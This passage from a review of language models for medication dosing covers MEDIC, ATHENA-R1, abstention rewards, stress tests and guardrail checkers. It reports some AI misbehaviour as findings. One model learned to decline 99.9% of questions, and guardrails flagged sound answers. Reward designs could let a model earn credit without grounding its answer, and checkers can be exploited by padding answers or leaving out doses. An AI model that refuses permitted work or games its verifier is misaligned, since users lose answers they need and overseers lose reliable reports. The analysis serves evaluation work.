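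Pais and colleagues took their measurements at Amazon Pharmacy, where a technician retypes the prescriber's directions in a standard format and a pharmacist checks them. A *near miss* is an error that the pharmacist catches before it reaches the patient.

MEDIC uses a small language model to pick out the dose, route, frequency and other parts of medication directions. Ordinary code then assembles them into a sentence and checks it against a drug database. The code suggests nothing if, for example, the directions conflict with the database, contain two values for the same part or leave out the frequency. When Amazon Pharmacy put MEDIC into use, near misses fell by 33% (confidence interval 26% to 40%).

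The researchers also compared MEDIC with other models on 1,200 past prescriptions. A model fine-tuned on 1.5 million examples would have caused 1.51 times as many near misses as MEDIC, and the best of several versions of Claude, prompted with examples, would have caused 4.38 times as many. One of Claude's errors added a bedtime dose of insulin, which could kill a patient.

MEDIC's rules let it write directions for roughly 80% of the prescriptions. On those, the fine-tuned model had 42% fewer near misses than MEDIC. MEDIC did better overall because it wrote no directions for the difficult cases, where the fine-tuned model made mistakes. The two systems didn't differ significantly on errors in dose or frequency alone.

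These results support the earlier suggestion that ordinary code should check doses where it can. They don't show that a model can find the right dose for a patient, because the prescriber had already chosen the dose. The Claude versions date from 2024 or earlier, so the comparison with MEDIC may be quite different today.

### How ATHENA-R1 learned to gather evidence

ATHENA-R1 is the most thorough attempt so far to combine reinforcement learning with look-up for drug questions. It comes from the Harvard laboratory that developed TxAgent. *An AI agent for treatment reasoning over a biomedical tool universe* describes its two-stage training, which starts from Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

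In the first stage, ATHENA-R1 learned by imitating 85,340 trajectories. TxAgent was trained on the same number, so ATHENA-R1 probably reuses its data. The trajectories contain 177,626 reasoning steps and 281,695 tool calls, and yielded 378,027 training examples.

In the second stage, the model works through treatment questions with access to the 212 live tools, and GRPO reinforces the higher-scoring trajectories. Fixed rules score six things:

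- whether the final answer is correct;
- whether the output has a valid format;
- whether the model gathered evidence;
- whether it reasoned in several steps;
- whether its tool arguments are grounded, which presumably means that it didn't invent a drug name or database identifier;
- whether it avoided repeating its reasoning.

Unlike an outcome reward, this reward gives the model a reason to look things up even when it already knows the answer. But as the paper describes them, none of the reward's six terms checks that the answer agrees with the retrieved text. If the model opened the Cobenfy label and then gave the dose for younger adults, it would lose the credit for a correct answer but could keep the credit for gathering evidence. If it opened the label but gave the right dose from memory, it could get the full reward. MedAgent-R1's reward has stricter requirements for support, at least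 for the claims in its evidence summary.

### What ATHENA-R1's tests say about doses

The paper uses five sets of questions. DrugPC is the 3,168-question test on drug labels described earlier, and the researchers kept its drugs out of the training data. BrandPC, GenericPC and DescriptionPC are versions of DrugPC that refer to drugs by brand name, generic name or description. TreatmentPC has 456 cases in which the right drug depends on the patient.

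| Model | DrugPC | TreatmentPC |
|---|---|---|
| ATHENA-R1 | 94.7% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5, without tools | 76.9% | 72.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.8% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3, before this training | 48.7% | 39.2% |

Two smaller models designed for tool use scored only 13.4% and 5.9% on TreatmentPC with the same tools, so access to the tools is not enough for a small model to do well.

Questions on dosage and administration make up about 16% of DrugPC. The paper describes ATHENA-R1's performance on this category, among others, as "consistently high", but doesn't give a figure. We can't work one out from the overall score of 94.7%, because the model could have reached that score by answering only 85% of the dosing questions and 96.5% of the others correctly.

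The scoring method could also hide some dosing errors. ATHENA-R1 writes its answer without seeing the options, and then GPT-5 matches that answer to one of four or five options. Suppose the model gives the right amount but too short an interval between doses, and only one option contains that amount. GPT-5 might choose that option, and the answer would count as correct even though a patient who followed it would take the medicine too often. A dosing test should compare the amount, unit, route and interval in the original answer with the drug label.

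The comparison with GPT-5 on DrugPC also has the same bias as TxAgent's comparison with GPT-4o, since only ATHENA-R1 could retrieve FDA documents.

TreatmentPC is closer to a clinical decision. Each case compares drugs for the same disease that differ in their warnings, interactions or suitability for certain patients. A dosing constraint can be the reason for rejecting a drug, but the answer is still a drug rather than a dose. In one published example about a child and a corticosteroid, DeepSeek-R1 answers that the drug is safe, while ATHENA-R1 retrieves the label and finds that the drug can suppress children's own production of steroid hormones. This illustrates what look-up can add, but a model could find that warning and still get the child's dose wrong.

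### How much did reinforcement learning add?

The paper reports TreatmentPC scores after each stage of training:

| Stage | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.2% | |
| After imitation | 66.5% | +27.3 points |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.8% | +8.3 points |

Imitation, which also taught the model to use the tools, therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement. Reinforcement learning added the equivalent of 38 more correct cases out of 456. This gain is useful and not easily explained by chance, although each score comes from a single run.

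ATHENA-R1's final score is 74.8% in this comparison, where it matched its own answers to the options, and 82.9% when GPT-5 did the matching. This 8.1-point difference is almost exactly the size of the gain from reinforcement learning. Because the reward favours correct answers, reinforcement learning may have improved the model's skill at picking the matching option as well as its choice of treatment. A score for the imitation-only model with GPT-5 doing the matching would help to separate the two effects, but the paper's text doesn't give one.

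The starting model scores 39.2% in both comparisons, even though they used different matching methods, according to the paper. One of the figures may come from the wrong method, which would affect the estimate for imitation but not the one for reinforcement learning.

Retrieval seems to matter more than the final stage of training. When researchers replaced TxAgent's real tools with made-up responses, its accuracy on multiple-choice DrugPC questions fell by 21 points. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and questions. On DrugPC with written answers, TxAgent reached 92.1% without reinforcement learning. ATHENA-R1 scored 94.7%, which is 2.6 points higher, and some of that gain may come from its newer starting model.

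In the earlier experiments, reinforcement learning improved FaithMed's calculations and how well MedAgent-R1 supported its claims. Either change could improve dosing, but neither experiment shows how much it reduces the number of wrong doses.

### Would a strong model with a search tool do as well?

A hospital that wants reliable doses may have a simpler option than training its own model, which is to buy access to a strong general model and connect it to a drug database. The ATHENA-R1 paper tested this with GPT-5 on TreatmentPC:

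| GPT-5's access to the 212 tools | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.2% |
| Optional | 66.9% |
| At least one call required | 70.2% |

The paper concludes that the limiting factor is a learned ability to reason over what the tools return, and that giving a frontier model access to the tools can't replace that ability. The result fits that explanation, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. When the tools were optional, GPT-5 used them on only 1% of the cases, or about five, yet its score fell by about 24 cases. Bad tool results could explain only a few of those losses, so most must have come from something else, such as the longer prompt or ordinary variation between runs.

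GPT-5 got about nine fewer cases right when it had to use a tool than when it had none, a difference that could easily be chance. A single call met the requirement, whereas TxAgent's training trajectories averaged about three, so GPT-5 may have made one call just to comply and then answered from memory. ATHENA-R1 had also practised with these tools through two stages of training, while GPT-5 had not used them before. A fairer test would give GPT-5 worked examples and instructions to open the relevant drug label before answering.

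Web search has given better results. In Xie and Zhang's *CURE-Bench* scores, it added 7.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 10.3 for Gemini 3 Pro, so a strong model can benefit from search without special training in medical tools. ATHENA-R1 might have done better than TxAgent, but we can't tell whether it would have beaten Gemini with search, because there are no results for all of these models on the same questions.

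ATHENA-R1 is still impressive for its size. With 8 billion parameters, it could run on a hospital's own computers, and it scored higher than GPT-5 on TreatmentPC when GPT-5 matched the answers for both models. When ATHENA-R1 matched its own answers, its lead was only 2.6 points, or about 12 cases. GPT-5 is also no longer current. Kousar and colleagues used the newer GPT-5.6-terra, but nobody seems to have tested it and ATHENA-R1 on the same dosing questions.

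In a 2026 comparison of general models with specialised medical products, the consultancy Darwin Research reports that the top Gemini and GPT models scored 97.4% on MedQA, a set of exam questions, against 89.6% for OpenEvidence, a product that answers doctors' questions from medical literature. Twelve clinicians also rated answers to 100 real queries from doctors at NYU Langone Health for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written each answer. The study compares whole products built on different models, so it can't isolate the effect of search, and none of the four ratings is specific to doses.

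In the *Peer Review File*, one reviewer of the study's first version accepted that general models may well score highly on standard benchmarks, but argued that flaws in the design and evaluation undermined the study's conclusions. High exam scores are also a poor guide to clinical work. Ren and colleagues found that models did much worse on decisions drawn from real hospital data than on exams.

### From test questions to patients

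Unlike most papers on this topic, the ATHENA-R1 paper reports how doctors and disease experts judged the model's advice. In the larger evaluation, 23 people from rare disease organisations, including clinicians, researchers and patient advocates, compared pairs of responses without knowing which model had written them. Across 110 evaluations, they preferred ATHENA-R1 95.5% of the time for how easy its reasoning was to follow, 61.8% of the time on possible harm, and only 58.2% of the time for accuracy.

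The other response usually came from Qwen3-8B, the model ATHENA-R1 started from. The comparison therefore shows what the tools and training added to a small model, not how ATHENA-R1 compares with the best models available. The gap between the preferences for clear reasoning and for accuracy is also a reason for caution, because visible sources make an answer more persuasive, and readers may value them even when the content is only a little better.

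Three physicians also rated ATHENA-R1's advice on three real hospital patients. These cases show that a rating for overall success can miss a lot.

In one case, ATHENA-R1 had to choose an ACE inhibitor (a type of blood pressure drug) for a man with heart failure and reduced kidney function who had just had a heart bypass operation. It chose enalapril, and the three physicians gave the advice average ratings of 3.50, 3.38 and 3.50 out of 5. The starting dose on enalapril's American label is 2.5 mg once a day for heart failure patients whose creatinine is above 1.6 mg/dL. This patient's creatinine was 1.7, so he needed an adjusted dose, but the question was only about which drug to use, and none of the eight rating criteria concerned the dose.

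Another patient, a woman with chronic kidney disease who took the blood thinner warfarin, had an infection after a knee replacement. ATHENA-R1 identified a dangerous interaction between warfarin and the proposed antibiotic, levofloxacin, and suggested alternatives including vancomycin, whose dose clinicians adjust for kidney function. The physicians again judged the choice of drug, with average ratings from 2.75 to 4.25.

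The last patient had severe asthma and needed a beta blocker after a heart attack. ATHENA-R1 correctly ruled out propranolol because it can narrow the airways. It then recommended metoprolol, bisoprolol or carvedilol, which the paper describes as having favourable profiles in asthma. That is wrong for carvedilol, which also blocks receptors in the airways. Its American label lists bronchial asthma as a contraindication and warns of deaths after single doses.

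A model trained to consult FDA labels recommended a drug that the FDA label rules out for this patient. All three physicians still gave the response at least 4 out of 5 for task success. Their average scores across the criteria were 4.75, 4.38 and 2.17, and the paper doesn't explain the low one. Checking each recommended drug against its list of contraindications would have caught the error.

In the paper's largest study, ATHENA-R1 predicted which side effects might be more common in patients with a particular combination of two diseases and a drug, and the researchers checked six predictions in the health records of 5.4 million people. They found a statistically significant association for three. For example, patients with high blood pressure and gout who took beta blockers had 1.84 times the odds of acute kidney failure. The records can't show that the drugs caused the problems, since sicker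 patients may be more likely to receive them. The study may help researchers find new risks, but it doesn't test the model's treatment advice, including whether the doses it gives are safe.

The paper describes ATHENA-R1 as a research system, not a bedside reference tool. No clinical trial appears to have tested whether it, or any other model trained by reinforcement learning to look up medical facts, reduces medication errors. As a practical first step, a pharmacy could follow the example of Amazon Pharmacy's test and let such a system propose doses for prescriptions that a pharmacist will check anyway. It could then count the wrong amounts, units, routes and intervals from versions of the system trained with and without reinforcement learning.

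## Testing for confident errors

A *confident error* is a wrong answer given with high confidence. If a model gives a wrong dose but adds that it couldn't find the label, the reader has a reason to check, but a confident error comes with no such warning. Counting wrong doses doesn't separate these cases because it doesn't show how sure the model was.

Training can reduce the number of errors while making the model more confident in those that remain. An outcome reward gives a right answer the same score whether or not the model hedges, and it gives no credit for admitting ignorance. Yang, Zeng and Li (*EchoSpec*, 2026) measured the effect on a search agent built from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They hid the Wikipedia passages needed to answer each question and allowed the model to decline. Before training, it declined 47% of the time. Within 100 steps of training with an outcome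 reward, the rate fell to between 3% and 14%, depending on the run.

A citation can make a confident error more convincing. Readers can use it to check the figure, but busy readers may assume the figure has already been checked and never open the source. Even those who open it may be misled if the figure comes from the wrong row, like the younger adults' dose on the Cobenfy label. The ATHENA-R1 evaluation didn't vary the citations alone, so it can't show how much trust they add. A direct test would show readers the same wrong dose with and without a citation and count how many accept it.

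### Three measures on ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten dosing questions and states its confidence in each. One of the answers it rates at 95% wrongly gives 4,000 mg as the daily maximum for Extra Strength Tylenol.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 70% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 40% | 2 | 1 | 1 |

*Calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. The gaps here are 15, 3.3 and 10 percentage points, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 3.3 + 0.2 × 10 = 10.5 points.

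*Accuracy at a given abstention rate* is the share of remaining answers that are right after a model withholds its least confident ones. For example, a model that answers ten questions and gets seven right has an accuracy of 70%. If it withholds the two least confident answers and six of the remaining eight are right, its accuracy rises to 75%. If it withholds five and four of the remaining five are right, its accuracy is 80%.

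Calculating the *error rate among high-confidence answers* requires a confidence cut-off. With a cut-off of 90%, one of the five high-confidence answers is wrong, so the rate is 20%.

Now suppose further training raises the model's accuracy to 80% but also makes it state 95% confidence every time.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 80% |
| Calibration error | 10.5 points | 15 points |
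| Accuracy after withholding half | 80% | 80% |
| Error rate among high-confidence answers | 20% | 20% |
| Number of confident errors | 1 | 2 |

The model makes fewer errors than before, but twice as many confident ones. Withholding answers no longer helps, because nothing distinguishes the wrong answers from the right ones. The share of high-confidence answers that are wrong hasn't changed, so a developer who reported only that rate would miss the increase in confident errors. Developers also need to report the number of confident errors per question asked.

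Calibration error can also mislead when used alone. If a model is 99% sure of each of 1,000 doses and gets 980 right, its calibration error is only 1 percentage point, but it has given 20 wrong doses with near certainty. A model that states 80% confidence in every answer and gets 80% right has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong doses.

Testing for confident errors requires a measure of the model's confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) describes training search agents to write a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each answer. Another option is to ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. If we treat agreement as confidence, GPT-5.6-terra was overconfident by about 39 points on the DoseBench questions.

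### The price of a wrong answer

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) points out that guessing is never worse than declining when a right answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. A guess with a 2% chance of being right earns 0.02 on average, while declining earns 0.

A penalty changes this. Suppose a wrong answer costs *L*, declining earns 0, and the model's chance of being right is *p*. Answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero only if

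p > L / (1 + L).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed before answering pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

A penalty of 99 means one wrong dose cancels the benefit of 99 right ones. That seems reasonable for methotrexate but excessive for a question about when to take a vitamin tablet.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes three versions of this idea. TruthRL uses a fixed penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, so a model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. ERT sets the penalty at t / (1 − t) for a target confidence *t*, so a 90% target gives a penalty of 9. RLCR has the model state its confidence *c* and combines a reward for correctness with the Brier score, (c − y)², where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer has a Brier score of 0.90 at 95% confidence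 and 0.16 at 40%. Over many questions, the model gets the lowest Brier score by stating its true chance of being right.

With RLCR's approach, a separate program compares the model's stated confidence with a threshold and withholds answers that fall below it, so a hospital could require 99% confidence for methotrexate and 90% for paracetamol without retraining the model. This works only if the stated confidence is accurate at the top of the range, where there are few errors to learn from.

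GRPO's scaling can cancel the size of the penalty for wrong answers, as it did with the penalty for searching. If one of four attempts declines and the other three are wrong, the declining attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 whether the penalty is 0.1 or 99. Yang and colleagues prove that the size cancels in any group without a right answer. When they trained a model with GRPO and a penalty of 0.1, it soon declined 61–79% of the questions it could have answered. They got better control by subtracting the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

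### What this training has achieved in search agents

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search Wikipedia and decline to answer when it couldn't find enough information. Their method, AWA-RL, gives no reward for a wrong answer and a small reward for declining. If declining earns 0.2, answering has a higher expected reward only when the model is more than 20% likely to be right, so the effect is much like penalizing wrong answers.

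The reward for declining depends on the question. The researchers first measure how often an ordinary search agent gets a question right, then set the reward at

1 − (success rate)^0.2,

and adjust it during training if the model declines too often or too rarely. For a question the agent gets right half the time, declining earns about 0.13. The exponent keeps the reward low to discourage the model from giving up early.

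The table shows averages over three sets of questions for models that had first learned to search by imitation.

| Reward for declining | Accuracy over all questions | Declined | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 74.7% |
| Set for each question | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

Setting the reward separately for each question clearly works better than the fixed reward of 0.2, giving more right answers overall and slightly fewer errors among the answers given. But a third of the answers are still wrong, which would be unacceptable for doses.

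The row for 0.8 is the most worrying. A well-calibrated model would answer only when it was more than 80% likely to be right, so more than 80% of its answers should be right, but only 74.7% were. Either the model misjudged its own knowledge or the training hadn't fully taught it to act on that knowledge. A threshold of 99% would be even harder to meet.

Yang and colleagues combine a penalty with training on altered search results. Their method, also called EchoSpec, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer if the model has retrieved the original source, and 0.25 if it hasn't. Declining earns 1 when the researchers have removed the evidence and 0 otherwise. A wrong answer incurs a penalty of 0.1. The model also gets a bonus for finding the source, whether it then answers or declines, so the bonus doesn't encourage guessing.

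On seven sets of ordinary questions, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 41.1% to 47.1%, compared with 42.3% in a run without the penalty. However, a penalty of 0.1 makes answering worthwhile at any confidence above about 9%. The experiment shows that a penalty can help, but it doesn't test the kind of confidence threshold a dosing system would need.

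The trained model also wasn't very good at detecting missing evidence. It declined to answer 37.6% of questions when the researchers removed the source and 27.8% when the source was available. A version built on Llama 3.1 did better, declining 52.5% and 25.0%, respectively.

The two papers also report conflicting results for AWA-RL. When Yang and colleagues tested the published AWA-RL model with its own prompt, it declined none of the questions with missing evidence. Differences in the prompt, the questions or the program that recognises refusals might explain the conflict. A hospital would have to repeat the test on its own system before relying on either result.

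During training, *CalibraRL* (2026) bases the reward for declining to answer a question on how many of the model's current answers to it are right. If most are wrong, declining earns more. If the model declines on every attempt, there are no answers to judge and it learns nothing from that question. A model that had come to decline every question about rare drugs would therefore have no incentive to start answering them.

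These search experiments used general-knowledge questions. In medicine, *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) gave models an explicit option to abstain and found that they used it more often when they were more uncertain. This is encouraging, but the study tested existing models and did not examine whether reinforcement learning can set the right threshold for abstaining on a dose question.

### When refusing becomes a habit

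Declining is easier than searching, so a model trained to decline may do it far too often. When Zhang and colleagues skipped the imitation stage and gave a fixed reward of 0.05 for declining, the model declined 99.9% of the questions. Nearly every answer is wrong early in training, so GRPO's scaling probably magnified the effect of this small reward.

Unhelpful refusals can also cause harm. Someone who can't get an answer from a cautious system may ask a careless one. If the user can call a pharmacist, a refusal delays them by a few minutes, but it could do much more harm at night, far from a hospital.

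A developer can include that cost in the reward. If declining costs *c* instead of earning 0, answering pays when

p > (L − c) / (1 + L).

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 9, adding a penalty of 1 for declining lowers the confidence the model needs to answer from 90% to 80%. The penalty for declining should apply only when the model could have found a safe answer. Otherwise it would punish the model for declining correctly.

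Other methods may produce this behaviour with fewer resources than training. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) argues for comparing training with better prompts and with a separate rule for which answers to release. Prompts have limits too. GPT-5.4-mini gave overcautious answers with the DoseBench checklist.

### A stress test for doses

An ordinary set of dosing questions gives a model few chances to make a confident error, because the right label is usually available and the patient's details are complete. A better test changes one thing at a time:

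| Change | What a good system does |
|---|---|
| Remove every passage that gives the right dose | Searches elsewhere, then declines |
| Add an old label, or one for a similar product | Uses the current label for the right product and mentions the conflict |
| Change 3,000 mg to 2,500 mg on the label | Follows the new figure |
| Change milligrams to grams on the label | Questions the figure |
| Leave out the weight of a child whose dose depends on it | Asks for the weight |

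Each altered question should appear beside its original, and the system should pass only if it handles both correctly. Otherwise a model that always declined would do well on much of the table.

The scoring also has to separate different kinds of refusal. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) uses a judge that sorts responses into "answer", "abstain" and "unanswerable". When a question leaves out the patient's weight, only a response that identifies the missing information should pass. A general suggestion to see a doctor is safe, but it doesn't show that the model detected the omission.

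Yang and colleagues removed answers from a search engine by searching for the question, the answer and the source passage, hiding every result that gave the answer, and repeating this until none did. Removing a drug's dose this way would mean hiding every copy of the label and every web page that quotes it. MedAgent-R1's test, which replaced the evidence with irrelevant text, is easier to run but doesn't show whether a model would detect that one figure was missing from an otherwise relevant label.

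Yang and colleagues also tested conflicting sources by leaving the original passage in place and adding one or more paraphrases of the same false claim. Across three sizes of Qwen2.5 and the Search-R1 model, a single false passage changed 29–48% of the answers that had been right, eight such passages changed 58–66%, and larger models were no less susceptible.

The copies misled the models mainly by pushing the original passage out of the top search results, since the models often stopped searching once they had seen an answer. With eight copies, models that hadn't retrieved the original passage adopted the false answer 70–85% of the time, compared with 25–34% for those that had. EchoSpec's training reduced the overall rate to 28.9% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

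The same situation could easily arise with drug doses even if no one plants false text, since the general ceiling for acetaminophen appears on far more pages than the limit for Extra Strength Tylenol. A model that picks the figure found on the most pages would choose the general ceiling. A good stress test would therefore include several pages with the general figure and only one with the product's limit.

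Developers can test whether the model reads the label by changing one digit on it, as in the altered-fact test of Search-G1. They can also change a digit in a finished answer to test whether the checker rejects it. Developers need both tests because the checker can miss a shifted decimal point even when the model copies perfectly.

*LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) has the closest results on missing patient details, from a medical calculation test in which half of the 800 cases lacked the information for a reliable calculation. The report's 27-billion-parameter calculation model had learned by imitation from 18,000 examples, including some with unit errors and missing or contradictory values. It flagged 94.0% of the impossible cases, but its precision of 75.5% means that it also flagged about 31% of the cases it could have calculated. Training reduced these needless refusals from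 about 49%, but slightly increased the share of impossible cases the model missed, from 4.2% to 6.0%.

The judge in the test should differ from the verifier used in training. Otherwise, a model that has learned to exploit the verifier, for example by padding its answers or leaving out doses, could pass the test the same way. Ordinary code could do much of the scoring, and a pharmacist could review the answers that the code can't parse.

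### How many questions are enough?

A system that answers 300 dosing questions without an error could still have a true error rate of about 1%. If the true rate is *e*, the chance of no errors in 300 independent questions is (1 − *e*)^300, which equals 5% when *e* = 0.00994. At 95% confidence, we can therefore rule out only rates above about 1%. At a 1% error rate, a service that answered 10,000 dosing questions a day would give about 100 wrong doses a day.

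A handy approximation is that no errors in *n* questions rules out rates above 3/n:

| Questions without an error | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A single error in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. GPT-5.4-mini approved none of the 114 prohibited doses when using the DoseBench checklist, so its true rate of wrong approvals on such questions could be as high as 2.6%.

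To show that fewer than 1% of high-confidence answers are wrong, a developer needs about 300 high-confidence answers without an error. If the system often declines to answer, getting those 300 will take many more questions. The developer also needs a separate set of 300 for each claim about a specific group, such as children, patients with kidney disease or medicines taken weekly. Rewording each of 30 questions ten times doesn't give 300 independent tests, because a model that has the wrong label for a drug will probably fail all ten versions of a question about it.

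Stress tests shouldn't be included in this calculation. They contain far more missing and conflicting labels than real use does, so they help find weaknesses but can't estimate how often patients would receive a wrong dose.

### LingSante MedGuard

Because no test of practical size can rule out rare errors, developers also check each answer before the user sees it. LingSante MedGuard is a *guardrail*, a model that reviews another model's response, labels it safe or unsafe and gives a reason. It has versions with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, all built from Qwen3.5. The "unsafe" label covers both responses that break a rule and responses that can't be confirmed safe from the available information, so a pharmacist has to read the reason to know which applies.

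Its developers first trained seven teacher models, a general one for risk judgments and six specialists, including the calculation model above. They then trained a single model to imitate the outputs of all seven. In a second stage, this model generated its own responses, and the teacher for each task scored them word by word.

The specialist model most relevant here searches for evidence before judging a claim. It learned from exam questions that the developers had turned into claim-checking tasks. GLM-5.2, a model with 753 billion parameters, produced the examples it imitated. In some examples, GLM-5.2 searched and then answered. In others, separate roles searched, identified gaps in the evidence and wrote the verdict. The developers merged these steps into one trajectory so that the specialist could learn why another search was needed.

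A second stage of training used a method based on GRPO, with these rewards:

- 1.1 for a right verdict in a valid format;
- −0.15 for a wrong verdict in a valid format;
- −0.75 for an invalid format;
- 0.1 extra for trying at least one search;
- −0.05 for each failed tool call, up to four.

The search bonus doesn't depend on what the search returns or whether the model uses the result. The reward is also the same for both kinds of wrong verdict, although approving a tenfold overdose is much worse than questioning a safe dose.

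The developers tested the specialist on two sets of medical questions. MedHallu has 353 pairs of answers, and the model judges each answer separately. MedHALT-NOTA has 1,000 multiple-choice questions in which the right response may be that none of the options is correct. The report doesn't include the two middle columns below, which are derived from its accuracy and F1 scores by assuming that each MedHallu pair has one correct answer and one false one, and that few outputs were invalid.

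| Size | MedHallu accuracy | False answers caught | Sound answers flagged | MedHALT-NOTA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 54.2% → 67.0% | 75% → 43% | 67% → 9% | 66.4% → 70.4% |
| 9 billion | 52.3% → 69.0% | 7% → 39% | 3% → 1% | 69.2% → 73.5% |
| 27 billion | 58.6% → 75.5% | 24% → 53% | 7% → 2% | 72.8% → 74.3% |

The largest specialist beat its teacher, which scored 63.0% and 73.3%, but still approved almost half of the false answers in MedHallu. The smallest specialist became more accurate, yet it approved more than twice as many false answers as it had before training. The untrained version had rejected most answers, often without searching, so it caught many false ones by accident. Both versions would be poor safety checks for doses, since the untrained one rejects too many correct answers and the trained one approves too many false ones.

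Imitation again produced most of the improvement. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 60.3% over the two tests before training, 67.1% after imitation and 68.7% after reinforcement learning. The trained specialist models searched on every question, though only about once per question on MedHallu.

The developers also used three judge models to check whether the specialist's verdicts were consistent with the evidence it retrieved and sufficiently supported by it. With GLM-5.2 as the judge, 74.9% of the largest version's verdicts passed, up from 49.0% before training. That rating may be generous, because GLM-5.2 was also the specialist's teacher. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which comes from a different family than the teacher or the specialist, 64.4% passed, up from 38.4%. The improvement is probably real, but about a third of the verdicts lacked adequate support by DeepSeek-V4-Flash's stricter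 standard.

The finished guardrail, which combines all the specialists, scored well on average but poorly on questions about drugs. The 27-billion-parameter version had a mean F1 of 87.4 out of 100 over 11 sets of questions. On versions of *RxSafeBench*, it scored 59.1 for drug interactions and 63.1 for contraindications, where guessing would score about 50. The other models also scored poorly on these questions, perhaps partly because of the possible answer-key flaws described earlier.

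In one failed experiment, reinforcement learning made a checker worse. When the developers trained the smallest guardrail with GRPO instead of the teachers' word-by-word scores, it drifted towards labelling responses "safe". Its F1 fell from 57.2 to 14.6 on interactions and from 58.0 to 18.5 on contraindications. A checker that approves nearly everything makes users more confident in wrong answers, because they believe the answers have been checked.

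### Trust but Verify

Osama, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, built a checker that needs no training. One language model plays five roles, each with its own instructions:

1. A router decides whether the question is medical.
2. A general assistant handles the questions that aren't.
3. A clinician proposes a treatment.
4. An extractor pulls out the drug and the condition.
5. An auditor searches the web for bans, withdrawals and safety alerts.

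If the auditor objects, the clinician tries again without that drug. The system allows up to three retries and declines if it finds no safe option.

The researchers wrote 103 multiple-choice questions in which the answer that looks right is a drug that regulators have withdrawn, banned or given a boxed warning. Rofecoxib, a painkiller withdrawn in 2004 because of heart risks, is one example. Five models chose these drugs 77–97% of the time when they answered directly, and 26–34% of the time with the auditor. The paper's main measure, which also counts some answers that named other drugs, fell by an average of 58 percentage points in the results table. The abstract gives a reduction of about 53%.

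That is a large effect, but the comparison is unfair to the models without the auditor. Their prompt told them to end with "The correct option is" and a letter, so they had no way to decline, while the clinician in the full system could reply that no safe option existed. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the option to refuse. *Knowing When to Abstain* found that offering this option affected models more than altering the questions did.

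The test also can't detect needless refusals. A system that declined every question would have a perfect safety score. Doctors prescribe many drugs that carry boxed warnings, including methotrexate and warfarin, so an auditor that rejected all such drugs would be useless in a clinic even though it would do well on this test.

The biggest gap in checking doses is that the extractor gives the auditor the name of the drug and the condition, but no amount, unit or interval. The auditor could stop a recommendation for rofecoxib, but it would approve methotrexate whether the answer said "weekly" or "daily". A version that checks doses would have to extract every part of the dose and the patient details that affect it.

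Osama and colleagues also tried a few commercial models that could search the web. In one case, GPT-5.3 selected rofecoxib even though its output included the fact that the drug had been withdrawn. A single case doesn't establish an error rate, and the multiple-choice format may have pushed the model to pick something. But because the model had found the relevant fact and failed to act on it, a second check could catch this kind of error even with the same sources.

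### Errors the checker shares with the model

A checker helps most when its errors are unrelated to the model's. If a model gets 2% of doses wrong and an unrelated checker misses 20% of wrong doses, only 0.4% of all doses are wrong and approved. This calculation doesn't hold if the checker and the model use the same sources, because both can then make the same errors.

Suppose a model gives 100 wrong doses, 60 because it misread a good label and 40 because its library contains an outdated label. The checker catches 80% of the misreadings but uses the same library, so it accepts all 40 outdated doses. It catches 48 errors and approves 52. Outdated labels therefore account for 77% of the remaining errors, up from 40% of the original ones. These errors are also the most convincing, since each has a citation and the checker's approval.

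Old labels are only one kind of shared error. If both systems use the same search engine, the same popular page about acetaminophen may keep both from finding the label for Extra Strength Tylenol. If the user didn't mention kidney disease, neither system will ask for a creatinine level unless its instructions require it. And if the same language model plays both roles, as in Trust but Verify, it may misread a table the same way in both.

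Changing the model helps with misreadings but not with errors in the reference library. A second source helps only if it is independent, so a website that copied its figures from the first label doesn't count. For doses, the checker could start from the official label for the exact product, confirm its date, and work out the permitted dose from the patient's details before seeing the model's answer. Working in that order makes a plausible but wrong figure less likely to influence the check.

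A developer can plant errors of each kind to measure how often the checker misses the same errors as the model. If the checker catches nearly all the changed digits but approves most of the doses from outdated labels, it is mostly checking whether the model copied the dose correctly, and its approval shouldn't raise anyone's confidence that the dose is current.
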